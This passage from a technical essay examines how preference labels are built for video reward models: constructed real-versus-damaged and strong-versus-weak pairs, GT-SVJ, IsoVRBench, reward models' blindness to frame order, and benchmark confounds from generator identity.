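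A narrow metric is the safer labeler for a static room or building filmed by a moving camera, where bent walls are the fault to fix and the scene has enough texture to match points. A judge that sees eight frames may miss a wall shifting by a few pixels. If a person walks through the room, one matrix can no longer describe the motion in the whole picture, because the person moves separately from the camera. Kupyn and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling only static scenes, and the tuned generator still improved on prompts with moving subjects. *WorldAlign* (2026) instead tracks moving subjects and masks them out before measuring the background, and it adds a separate penalty for too little camera movement. The background measurement still doesn't show whether the person opened the door mentioned in the prompt, so those labels have to come from a judge or a human rater.

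## Can a pair be labeled by the way it was made?

Geometric labels still require measuring every finished clip. Constructed pairs don't, because the label follows from how the two clips were made. A researcher can label an original video as better than a deliberately damaged copy, a real video as better than a generated version of the same scene, or a strong model's output as better than a weaker model's. Such labels take little work to produce and are mostly right. But the two clips often differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as camera grain or traces of editing, and a reward model can fit the labels by detecting those differences without learning what people like.

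### A real video against a damaged copy

Most preference pairs require generating clips first. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* that the generator CogVideoX takes about 550 seconds to make one 720p clip on an Nvidia H100 chip. They instead use a real video as the winner and an edited copy as the loser. The edits reverse the copy, shuffle stretches of up to a fifth of its frames, blur it, shift its colors, add noise, or combine several of these. The real videos come from a public collection of 5 million captioned clips, so the supply of pairs is practically unlimited.

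Unlike a sum of CLIP scores, these labels depend on the order of the frames, because the reversed copy is always labeled worse. The rule gives a firm label even when the two copies look about equally good, as with a video of a swinging pendulum.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B with DPO on such pairs and added the ordinary training loss on the real videos. Thirty people then rated clips from 1 to 5.

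| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| Real videos only | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Real videos and damaged copies | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Training on real videos alone raised motion quality by 0.6 points, and adding the damaged copies as losing clips raised it by another point, so the losing clips seem to have helped. The study didn't include a generator trained on human or judge labels, so we can't tell how constructed labels compare with them.

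The main objection is that a generator's own faults look different from the edits used to damage a clip. Generators deform hands and make objects vanish, but they seldom play a scene backward. Cheng, Dong and colleagues concede that their edits "imperfectly mimic generative artifacts". To address this, they combine edits to the timing with edits to the picture, but they support this approach with only one prompt, about a woman walking through a market. Picture edits alone gave a sharper clip with wrong leg movements, timing edits alone gave smoother but blurry movement, and the combination improved both. One prompt is too little to show that this works in general. The paper's theorems about training on clips unlike the generator's own start from generated clips that people have ranked, so the theorems don't settle whether a damaged copy is useful as the losing clip in a pair.

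A damaged copy also shares most of its content with the original. As with DenseDPO's aligned pairs, DPO can then make the generator worse at the shared parts, which here are real footage. Wu, Kag and colleagues point to a similar result for language models, where DPO on pairs of answers that differ by only a few words can make the better answer less likely. The added loss on real videos should counteract this, but Cheng, Dong and colleagues don't test their method without it.

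### A real video against a generated one

If a generator makes the losing clip, the clip at least has the kind of faults that generators produce. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired real videos as winners with generated clips as losers to improve human movement, which CogVideoX-5B often gets so wrong that none of its clips deserves to win. They collected about 5,000 stock videos of everyday actions such as eating, walking and sports. A vision-language model captioned each video, and the generator made three clips from the caption, which gave roughly 15,000 pairs. Nobody had to compare clips, but annotators checked the real videos by hand.

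Ten people then evaluated clips for 18 test cases. For overall quality, RealDPO scored 73.3%, the original generator 65.6%, and a version trained only on the real videos 58.2%. Two methods that use reward models trained on human feedback, LiFT and the VideoReward team's version of DPO, scored 67.3% and 61.0%. Cheng, Yang and colleagues call these figures win rates, but win rates among five methods would average 50%, and these average 65%. The figures fit average ratings on the study's 1-to-5 scale, given as a percentage of the maximum. RealDPO's average rating would then be 3.67 and the original generator's 3.28.

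That is a modest gain on very few cases, and Qwen2-VL's scores for motion quality didn't confirm it. On the same test set, Qwen2-VL gave RealDPO 91.7% and both reward-model methods 92.0%. RealDPO may have preserved movement better, however. VBench counted 10 of RealDPO's 18 clips as dynamic, the same number as for the original generator, compared with 9 for the VideoReward team's method and 7 for LiFT.

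In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared constructed pairs with human labels more directly. Each of their "GT-Pairs" consists of a real video and a generator's attempt to produce the same scene from a frame and a caption of that video. They exclude static footage and videos with frequent cuts, and give both clips the same resolution, frame rate and length, which removes the most obvious clues to which one is real.

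They trained one copy of Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator, on 4,932 of these pairs, a second on 4,932 hand-labeled pairs of generated clips, and a third on both sets. People then compared the videos the copies generated for overall look and smoothness.

| GT-Pair version compared with | GT-Pair better | Same | GT-Pair worse | GT-Pair's share, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 278 | 75 | 141 | 66% |
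| Version trained on hand labels | 217 | 183 | 95 | 70% |
| Version trained on both sets | 240 | 110 | 142 | 63% |

Training on the constructed pairs worked clearly better than training on hand-labeled pairs, even when there was twice as much hand-labeled data. The annotators may still have picked the better clip in each pair, but both clips were generated and both may be poor. Du and colleagues labeled 9,788 pairs in about ten days, and only 10.9% of their data had both a good winner and a clear difference. If the training pairs came from that batch, at most about a fifth of them can have met this standard. The experiment therefore tests the kind of winning clip as much as the source of the labels.

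### When the real clip is too easy to recognize

Pairs of real and generated clips can also make DPO unstable. Its loss depends only on how much the generator's error on the better clip has risen since training began, minus the rise on the worse clip. If the error rises by 0.2 on the real clip and by 0.5 on the generated one, the difference is −0.3, so the loss falls even though the generator has become worse at predicting both. Du and colleagues saw the loss drop sharply while both errors climbed and the videos developed a grid-like blur.

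Their remedy adds the generator's ordinary error on the real clip to the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(−β × (g(better) − g(worse))) + r × error(better)

By default, r equals β times one minus the sigmoid in the first term, so the added term has less weight as the generator learns to separate the clips. Du and colleagues compared plain DPO with several values of r on 12,000 pairs that covered people, animals, machines and animation. With a small r, quality still declined during training. When r was about the default or higher, the error on real clips fell below its starting value and quality gradually improved.

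Human comparisons also support the remedy. On the human-activity videos, people preferred the remedied version of DPO to plain DPO in 67% of comparisons without a tie, and to ordinary training on the real videos in about 65%. Ordinary training also reduced movement, lowering VBench's dynamic degree from 0.521 to 0.469, while the remedied version raised it to 0.543.

These ablations show that the added term prevents collapse, but not which clues the generator used to separate the clips. Du and colleagues attribute the instability to DPO itself, but it may also arise because real footage is so easy to recognize. Comparing the same training curves on the hand-labeled pairs could test this.

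The shortcut may do little harm when training a generator, since the aim is largely to make videos that are hard to tell from real ones. But a reward model usually has to compare two generated clips, and a sign that a clip is generated doesn't help it choose between them.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

A constructed pair doesn't need to include a real video. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair of answers can improve a language model even if both are worse than what the model already writes. Imitating the better answer would make the model worse, but preference training can still help because the difference between the two answers indicates a direction in which to improve.

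Their largest experiment labeled pairs by model size, always preferring the answer from a 3-billion-parameter model to the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same starting point, across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used answers from much larger models and roughly $10,000 worth of GPT-4o scoring on the same 271,000 prompts. For text, at least, labels based on how a pair was made can replace a judge's, although the two methods also labeled different answers.

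Some of the labels must be wrong, because the smaller model occasionally writes the better answer. Geng and colleagues tested whether it still mattered which answer was labeled as better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model on 50,000 prompts, and its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed every label, the score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. These changes are small, but they suggest that the gain came from the difference in quality and not simply from more training.

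Another of their experiments shows how such training can go wrong. They started with a model that put about six bold headings in each answer and trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two. The model then wrote 81 headings per answer, with almost every word in one. When both answers in the training pairs had three headings, the number hardly changed. The model had extended the difference within the pairs far beyond the examples. If a weaker video generator also makes darker clips, a model trained on strong-over-weak pairs could learn to favor brightness in the same way.

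Video researchers have built similar pairs. *IsoVRBench* includes some made by replacing a stronger generator with a weaker one, and these pairs can be labeled only for overall quality. Cheng, Yang and colleagues describe RDPO, which makes both clips of a pair by adding controlled noise to real videos and combines DPO with ordinary training.

### How GT-SVJ turns a generator into a reward model

In *GT-SVJ*, Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on constructed pairs. They believe that vision-language models, the starting point for most recent video reward models, treat a video too much like a set of separate frames. So they start from the generator CogVideoX, which had to learn how frames follow one another.

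CogVideoX first compresses a video into latent frames, small grids of numbers from which it can reconstruct the picture. A 49-frame clip becomes 13 latent frames. In GT-SVJ, these pass through layers of the generator, and a small added network turns the result into one number per latent frame. Training adjusts this network and a small set of extra weights in the last 10 of the generator's 30 layers. Adapting the middle 10 layers instead was slightly more accurate, but adapting the last 10 made training about 1.5 times faster.

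The number is an energy, which works like an upside-down score. An energy-based model treats a video x as more probable when its energy E(x) is lower:

P(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible videos, which is too large a sum to compute. Shekhar and colleagues avoid it by comparing real videos with negatives, which are clips that should have a high energy:

loss = E(real) − E(negative) + β × (E(real)² + E(negative)²)

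The first two terms push the energies apart, and the squared terms stop them from growing without limit. With β at 0.2, the loss reaches its minimum of −2.5 when every real video has an energy of −2.5 and every negative has an energy of 2.5.

This stage uses about 20,000 real videos from the internet and 30,000 clips from several generators, none of which need human labels. If all the negatives were generated clips, the network could use superficial signs to tell them from real videos. Shekhar and colleagues therefore also make negatives by editing the latent frames of real videos.

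| Negative for a real video | How it is made | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Patch swap | Exchange one area of the picture between two time segments | 20% |
| Frame shuffle | Reorder some of the latent frames | 18% |
| Frame drop | Replace some latent frames with copies of the ones before | 18% |
| Noisy segment | Add random noise to one time segment | 10% |
| Temporal slice swap | Exchange two whole time segments | 4% |
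| Generated video | Use a generator's clip instead of an edit | 30% |

They set these shares by training the network on each edit alone and giving more weight to the edits that took longer to learn. They list similar shares for editing generated clips but don't explain whether the unedited clip counts as the better one. If it does, those pairs would be especially useful, because the network couldn't pick the better clip by recognizing real footage.

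Editing latent frames may also leave its own clue. CogVideoX computes each latent frame partly from the earlier ones, so it would probably never produce a shuffled sequence from an actual video. The network could learn to detect the mismatch between latent frames without learning what implausible movement looks like.

### How much human labeling is left?

A video with low energy resembles real, undamaged footage, but it isn't necessarily the one people prefer. Shekhar and colleagues therefore replace the small added network and train the model on human ratings of 21 aspects of quality from the VisionReward dataset. They then combine the 21 predictions into one score, using human preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss.

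This stage uses 30,400 human-annotated videos, almost as many as the 33,000 used for VisionReward. The paper describes this as 65 times less data, but that figure compares its number of videos with VisionReward's 2 million answers about those 33,000 videos. The claim of six times less data than VideoReward also mixes units, comparing 30,400 videos with 182,000 labeled pairs.

The table gives each reward model's agreement with human preferences, with ties left out. MonteBench is a test set from the VisionReward paper.

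| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | MonteBench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 72.1% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 62.3% | 73.6% |
| GT-SVJ | 75.2% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| GT-SVJ, energy training on clips of one length | 62.4% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| GT-SVJ, no energy training | 59.1% | 73.6% | 63.2% |

GT-SVJ leads on two of the three benchmarks. Its largest lead is on MonteBench, where it probably benefits from training on annotations by the same team, much as VideoReward benefits on VideoGen-RewardBench. Its lead of about two points on GenAI-Bench is better evidence that the method works.

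GT-SVJ doesn't receive the text prompt, so it can't check whether a clip shows what the prompt describes. Shekhar and colleagues attribute its lower score on VideoGen-RewardBench to differences in the data, but the missing prompt may also contribute.

### Did the damaged clips prevent the shortcut?

The last row of the table shows that the energy training helps. Without it, agreement was 16 points lower on GenAI-Bench, 4 points lower on MonteBench and 5 points lower on VideoGen-RewardBench. But when the energy training used only six-second clips, the gain on GenAI-Bench was 3 points. The other 13 came from cutting some clips to between two and six seconds, which probably helped because GenAI-Bench consists mostly of short clips.

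Shekhar and colleagues tested the effect of the damaged clips in a separate ablation. With only generated clips as negatives, the loss quickly approached its minimum and the gradients shrank almost to zero, so the network had little left to learn. This confirms that real and generated videos are easy to tell apart. With damaged clips added, the loss fell more gradually, and agreement with human preferences on validation data was 2% to 3% higher.

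The remedy seems to help a little, but the slower fall in the loss shows only that the task became harder, and the benchmark results don't include a version trained without damaged clips. A more informative test would use the energy network to rank pairs of generated clips before it trains on any human ratings. Agreement with human raters well above 50% would show that it had learned something about quality from constructed pairs alone.

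Another remedy is to compare only real videos. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for single attributes, such as an oil-painting look. The reward model learns from real examples with and without the attribute, so it can't succeed by detecting generated footage. But the examples may still differ in subject or scene, and a generator's clips may look unlike any of them.

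To control for differences in content, Weng and colleagues search for examples that show similar things but have opposite labels. To make the training data more relevant to the generator, they run it twice on each prompt from the same noise, once with the attribute requested and once without, and use the results to decide how often each real example appears in training. They report stronger attributes and competitive overall quality. But someone still has to determine which real examples have the attribute, so the method saves less labeling work than constructing pairs does.

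## What happens when the two clips differ in only one property?

*IsoVRBench* tries to remove clues such as camera grain and editing marks from constructed pairs. It starts from a generated video, called the anchor, and makes a second clip that differs from it in one property. Neither clip is real footage, so recognizing a camera recording doesn't help a reward model choose between them. The paper uses these pairs to test existing reward models and then to train new ones.

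### What makes a pair valid

A pair has to meet three conditions. The way it is made must determine which clip is better, so that nobody needs to label it. The clips must differ only in the property in question. People must also be able to see the difference, since a reward model shouldn't be penalized for missing one that nobody notices.

Checking that an intervention changes only the intended property is harder than it sounds. An intervention called Motion Re-gen keeps some of the anchor's frames and regenerates the ones between them, which should affect only the movement. Yet when raters judged the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the anchor in 17 of the 20 pairs for which they picked a winner. In 17 corresponding pairs of still frames, they never preferred the anchor. Poor movement apparently makes a clip look worse even when people are judging only the picture, so human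 labels for visual quality may partly reflect movement.

The researchers therefore used still frames to check whether the difference between the clips was confined to one property. For each of 45 clips, raters compared the two versions at the frame where they differed most. They rated 41 pairs equal and split three to one on the other four.

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight interventions. The last column shows the highest accuracy among nine reward models, excluding ties.

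| Intervention | How the worse clip differs | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Same frames in a different order | 61.0% |
| Frame Hold | Some frames repeat in place of others | 71.9% |
| Motion Re-gen | New movement between unchanged keyframes | 84.9% |
| Attribute Edit | One attribute of the content is different | 79.1% |
| Reduced Steps | Fewer steps of noise removal | 83.4% |
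| Aligned Weak Gen | Weaker generator, aligned with the anchor | 79.5% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | Weaker generator with 5 billion parameters | 91.1% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Weaker generator with 1.3 billion parameters | 83.5% |

The last three interventions only loosely count as changing a single property, because a weaker generator makes every aspect of a clip worse. Generator size is also only a rough guide to how visible the difference is. Eight of the nine reward models were worse at distinguishing the anchor from the 1.3-billion-parameter generator's clips than from the larger generator's clips.

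### Shuffling frames and skipping steps

An anchor lasts about five seconds and has 81 frames. To make a Temporal Shuffle pair, the researchers shuffled those frames and labeled the original as better. Shuffling a nearly still clip would change little, so they first measured how much the pixels change between sampled frames, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A typical clip changes by about 12. They kept the 1,000 anchors with the most movement, which change by 18.3 to 56.1.

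Both clips then have the same sharpness, colors and objects, and a model that averages the scores of all the frames can't tell them apart.

For Reduced Steps, the generator starts from the same prompt and random seed but removes the noise in 8 steps instead of 50. Changing the number of steps adjusts the strength of the intervention. With 16 steps, the nine reward models picked the anchor in 53.8% to 69.2% of pairs, excluding ties. With 8 steps, the range was 48.0% to 83.4%, and some models changed rank. A low score on one intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers chose a mild version of it, unless people find the same pairs easy.

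Raters agreed with the constructed label on 347 of 360 pairs (96%), with 45 pairs for each intervention. Agreement was 100% on Temporal Shuffle, 93% on Frame Hold and 84% on Reduced Steps. Reduced Steps accounts for about half of the 13 disagreements, and roughly one in six of its labels marks a clip that raters didn't prefer. The samples are small, so even agreement on all 45 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 93%. But the researchers need to do this check only once per intervention, and can then make as many pairs as they like.

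### Do reward models notice the order of frames?

The table covers the nine reward models and two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. It compares their accuracy on shuffled clips with their average accuracy on the three interventions that use a weaker generator. The first and last columns count ties as wrong.

| Model | Shuffled clips | Shuffled clips, ties left out | Weaker generators |
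|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 61.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | about 59% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1% | about 57% | 74.8% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 54.2% | 57.9% | 77.2% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6% | 53.1% | 77.6% |
| VideoScore v1 | 49.5% | 55.6% | 78.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 47.7% | 48.5% | 79.7% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 45.0% | 81.3% |
| VideoScore2 | 38.2% | 54.0% | 52.5% |
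| VisionReward | 27.7% | 47.4% | 71.2% |
| LiFT | 11.9% | 43.0% | 22.7% |

People chose correctly on every pair, while VideoReward scored 60.8%, which is what a model would get by choosing correctly on about a fifth of the pairs and choosing at random on the rest.

The lowest scores come mainly from ties. LiFT produces only ten different scores and gives 40% of clips the same one, 0.9, so it ties on 61% of pairs across the benchmark. With ties excluded, LiFT and VisionReward perform close to chance, like most of the other models. Neither reliably prefers shuffled clips.

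PickScore works as a control because it scores still frames without access to their order. It avoids ties, probably because it scores only six of the 81 frames, and shuffling puts different pictures in those six positions. PickScore is also the best of the eleven labelers on pairs with a weaker generator, so a developer who chose a labeler by how well it separates good generators from bad ones would have picked one that cannot detect a shuffle.

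### Getting a judge to commit

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL scored each clip with a digit from 0 to 9. Comparing those digits directly produced ties on 17% to 20% of pairs for GPT-4.1 and about half of pairs for Qwen3-VL. The researchers instead averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. Suppose a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% for the first clip, and 70% and 30% for the second. Its most likely answer is 7 both times, but the weighted averages are 7.4 and 7.3, so the first clip wins.

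This reduced ties to under 1% for both judges. Asking Qwen3-VL for a score with two decimals didn't work, because it used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs. Expected digits could also reduce ties for judges such as the Gemini model that tied on about 92% of pairs in the test by Tong and colleagues, if the developer can access the probabilities. But they don't give the judge any new information, and the results on frame order stayed the same.

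GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was the only proprietary judge in the study, so newer ones may do better on shuffled clips.

### Why more frames don't help

Varying the number of frames within each model made little difference, on average, to accuracy on shuffled clips, so the errors probably don't arise just because a model sees too little of the clip, such as eight frames out of 81. For VideoReward, the accuracy gap between Frame Hold and Temporal Shuffle grew from 8.5 points with four frames to 16.2 with 32. Denser sampling makes a repeated frame easier to spot, but recognizing a shuffle requires relating frames that are far apart.

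The weakness probably comes from the vision-language models that most video reward models start from. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) gave sixteen open models the same questions with a black screen, a single frame, shuffled frames and the original video. Most of the benefit of seeing the video came from having several different frames, and having them in the right order added almost nothing. This held at sampling rates from 0.5 to 24 frames per second. The sixteen models included Qwen2-VL-2B, on which Liu and colleagues built VideoReward.

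The questions may partly explain results like these. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1% of questions about colliding objects correctly with ordered frames and 40.0% with shuffled ones. With 105 questions, that is a difference of three answers. They caution that shuffling doesn't hide all information about time. For instance, a viewer can tell from shuffled frames that a glass was whole before it was broken.

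But models can also fail to use frame order when it matters. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL recognized emotions about equally well in ordered and shuffled clips, scoring 0.551 and 0.554. Models designed for the task, without a language component, did far worse on the shuffled clips, so frame order contained useful information that Qwen3-VL didn't use.

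### Repeated frames and the preference for stillness

VideoReward did better on Frame Hold, where it scored the original higher in 71.6% of pairs. A separate study suggests that this result depends heavily on the clips. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 120 edited videos and made copies with less movement. The mildest copy keeps every second frame and shows it twice. VideoReward's overall score was higher for the original than for this copy in only 35% of cases, and its motion-quality score in only 11%. In a smaller study with some of the same editing models, people preferred the original in 96% of votes.

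The two benchmarks may repeat frames for different lengths. The edited videos also came from older editing models, whose output may flicker, and repeating frames would hide some of the flicker. VideoReward's accuracy on one set of repeated frames is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

Li and colleagues' main measure is how often at least one of three copies with less movement outscored the original. Random scores would produce 75%, so VideoReward's 76% for overall quality isn't evidence of motion bias, but its 98% for motion quality is. A developer who used the motion-quality score to label motion would often favor the clip with less movement.

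They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a recent judge from Anthropic, on another set of edited videos. On a scale from 1 to 7, it gave the originals an average of 5.29, completely frozen copies 3.71, and the most mildly edited copies 5.38. A recent judge can therefore recognize a frozen clip but miss the kind of stutter that people notice almost every time.

### What knowing the generators is worth

Developers' usual benchmarks didn't reveal these weaknesses. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on shuffled clips had rank correlations of only −0.15 to +0.37 with accuracy on five published benchmarks. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a model can detect shuffled frames.

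To find out what the benchmarks do measure, the researchers tried to predict human preferences without looking at any videos. For each pair, they chose the clip from whichever generator had won more often against the other in a separate part of the data. On VideoGen-RewardBench, for example, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%, so choosing Kling when the two are paired will usually match the human label.

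| Benchmark | Generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

A model trained on pairs that differed only in which generator made each clip scored higher than VideoReward on all three benchmarks. The researchers ran every model themselves, and their figures for VideoReward are up to three points lower than those published earlier. The VBench-2.0 comparison used 2,494 pairs from four of the benchmark's dimensions.

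The human labels can still be right, because better generators do produce better clips. But a reward model can score well by recognizing which generator made a clip, and the benchmark can't distinguish that from judging the clip itself. The nine reward models rank in the same order on GenAI-Bench as on the Weak Gen (5B) pairs, which suggests that GenAI-Bench mainly tests whether a model can separate strong generators from weak ones. That skill doesn't help when training a generator, because both clips come from the same one.

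Text benchmarks have had the same problem. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticized testing reward models on answers from language models of different strength. When they instead tested small changes in content, with differences in writing style as a distraction, even leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy, below chance.

It is less certain whether VideoReward relies on generator identity. On VBench-2.0, it gave the two generators from its training data higher win rates than people did, and it gave the two new generators lower ones. CogVideo won 28.1% of its comparisons when people judged them and 40.9% when VideoReward did, which is close to its 44.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench. This pattern is consistent with VideoReward having learned how good each generator used to be. But with only four generators, the researchers calculate that the pattern would occur by chance one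 time in eight.

### Training on 160,000 constructed pairs

The researchers next made 20,000 training pairs for each intervention and trained two reward models on them. IsoVRM-Q2 starts from Qwen2-VL-2B and uses no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR starts from VideoReward, which had already been trained on human labels. Both models have the same architecture and size as VideoReward, so the three differ mostly in their training data. The table shows their agreement with human preferences, excluding ties.

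| Reward model | Labels | VBench-2.0 | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Human | 56.3% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | Constructed | 60.1% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 61.2% |
| IsoVRM-VR | Both | 63.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2 beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0, this time on all 11,029 pairs, and trailed it on the other three benchmarks. It came within two points of VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench, which is impressive for a model trained without human preference labels, especially since VideoReward probably has an advantage there. On MJ-Bench-Video, IsoVRM-Q2 got six fewer pairs right than VideoReward, but the results there mean little because the benchmark has only 116 pairs.

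The gain on *VBench-2.0* (2025) may be related to how people labeled it. Its annotators chose between two clips on one criterion at a time, much as the constructed pairs isolate one property.

The new models may instead be more accurate because they learned to favor stronger generators more consistently. People preferred Kling in 64.6% of its VBench-2.0 comparisons and CogVideo in 28.1%, while IsoVRM-VR gave them win rates of 81.2% and 9.7%. Exaggerating the difference raises accuracy on a benchmark where the better generator usually wins. Three of the eight interventions train models to rank generators this way. Without those three, IsoVRM-Q2 lost only 0.5 to 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, GenAI-Bench and MJ-Bench-Video, so the other five supply most of what it learned for those tests. The published comparison doesn't cover VBench-2.0, the benchmark for which this result would matter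 most.

Adding constructed pairs to human labels raised accuracy on VBench-2.0 from 56.3% to 63.5%, made no difference on VideoGen-RewardBench, and lowered accuracy on GenAI-Bench by 1.7 points. Such additions can do more damage. When Li and colleagues trained their reward model only to reject unnatural movement, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with human quality ratings. Adding a loss that kept the model close to its earlier judgments raised the correlation to 0.57.

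### Faults the models have already seen

On new pairs from *IsoVRBench*, the two IsoVRM models scored about 23 points higher than VideoReward on average. IsoVRM-Q2 reached 84.9% on shuffled clips and IsoVRM-VR reached 89.5%, so a reward model can learn to detect frame order if its training requires it. However, although the test prompts are new, the test uses the same eight interventions as training.

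Both models were at least 99% accurate on six interventions, including Reduced Steps, where people agreed with the label only 84% of the time. On Reduced Steps, the models must pick up traces of the shortened process that raters don't see or don't mind. A model can therefore still learn a shortcut from clips that differ in one property if the change leaves a mark that is easier to detect than the fault itself. For example, a shuffled clip contains sudden jumps, and a model could learn to penalize jumps without learning which event should come first. Frame Hold may limit this, because a model that always preferred smaller changes between frames would give wrong answers there.

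Experiments by Li and colleagues show why such opposing pairs matter. They trained their reward model to prefer originals to copies with repeated frames, and to copies in which every frame was randomly shifted and rotated. A model trained without the second kind of pair chose the original over a jittery copy only 53% of the time, because it had learned to favor more movement whether or not the movement made sense.

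Their full model also handled some faults missing from its training. It preferred the original to three new kinds of slowed or frozen copies in 91% to 100% of cases. When the researchers gave clips coherent movement from a different video, the model agreed with people only 77% of the time. Learning one fault therefore seems to help more with similar faults than with those that require a different judgment. A similar test for IsoVRM would leave one intervention out of training and then test on it.

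*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains text reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one important attribute, and also on pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, which it labels as ties. For video, labeling two equally good clips with different camera grain as a tie could teach the model to ignore the grain.

### Did people prefer the resulting generators?

The researchers then used each reward model to tune Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a generator with 5 billion parameters. For each prompt, the generator makes eight clips and the reward model scores them. Training makes the generator more likely to produce clips like those that scored above the group's average. The researchers named the IsoVRM-tuned version IsoWan.

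Raters compared the three tuned generators on 80 new prompts in three passes. Each generator appeared in 480 comparisons. The generator tuned with IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its comparisons, the one tuned with IsoVRM-VR won 51.2%, and the one tuned with VideoReward won 43.3%. The two IsoVRM versions beat the VideoReward version 56.2% and 57.1% of the time.

These leads are small for the size of the study. If all 240 decisions in a direct comparison were independent, 56% would be about two standard errors above an even split, but the three passes covered the same 80 pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger. The passes agreed on only 59.4% of choices, for a kappa of 0.18. Within a pass, raters almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which random choices would produce for a quarter of the prompts, so they weren't answering carelessly. Their preferences were consistent within each pass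 but differed from one pass to the next, as one would expect if the generators were close in quality. The study left out the untuned generator, so it doesn't show whether people liked any of the tuned versions better than the original.

VBench-2.0 scores put the generators in a slightly different order. The table shows some of the 18 dimensions.

| Dimension | Untuned | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
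|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view consistency | 30.7 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Diversity | 47.6 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Human anatomy | 84.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| Dynamic spatial relationships | 27.5 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Mechanics | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Motion order | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Average of all 18 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Average without multi-view consistency | 48.3 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 50.4 |

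Much of the advantage comes from multi-view consistency. Removing this dimension shrinks IsoVRM-VR's lead over VideoReward from 2.6 points to 0.6. The paper warns that this reverses the lead, but in its own scores that happens only when diversity is removed as well. IsoVRM-Q2, the version people liked best, falls 1.3 points behind VideoReward when only multi-view consistency is removed. The average also gives diversity, scored on 10 videos, the same weight as human anatomy, scored on 264.

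Training a reward model to detect shuffled frames didn't improve the generator's ordering of events. The motion order score, which measures whether actions happen in the sequence the prompt describes, fell in all three tuned versions. The two skills are different, since a clip can run smoothly and still show the second action first.

The constructed pairs may be missing information about spatial relationships. Tuning with VideoReward raised the spatial relationships score by 20 points, compared with 9 for IsoVRM-Q2 and 3 for IsoVRM-VR. None of the eight interventions directly moves an object to the wrong place, although someone could add one that does. It would be much harder to write an intervention that makes a scene dull or a joke unfunny. Because each pair varies only one property, it also contains no information about the trade-offs people make whenever they choose between two ordinary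 clips, such as how much blur they will accept in return for better movement.

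## Which of the labeler's errors reach the reward model?

A reward model learns a labeler's mistakes if they follow a pattern, and they become part of its score. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over a large dataset. We can work out both cases with the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Random errors

Suppose people prefer clip A to clip B with probability p, and a labeler passes on a person's choice but flips it at random with probability e. The label is A if the person prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the person prefers B and a flip does occur:

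P(label is A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label is A) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

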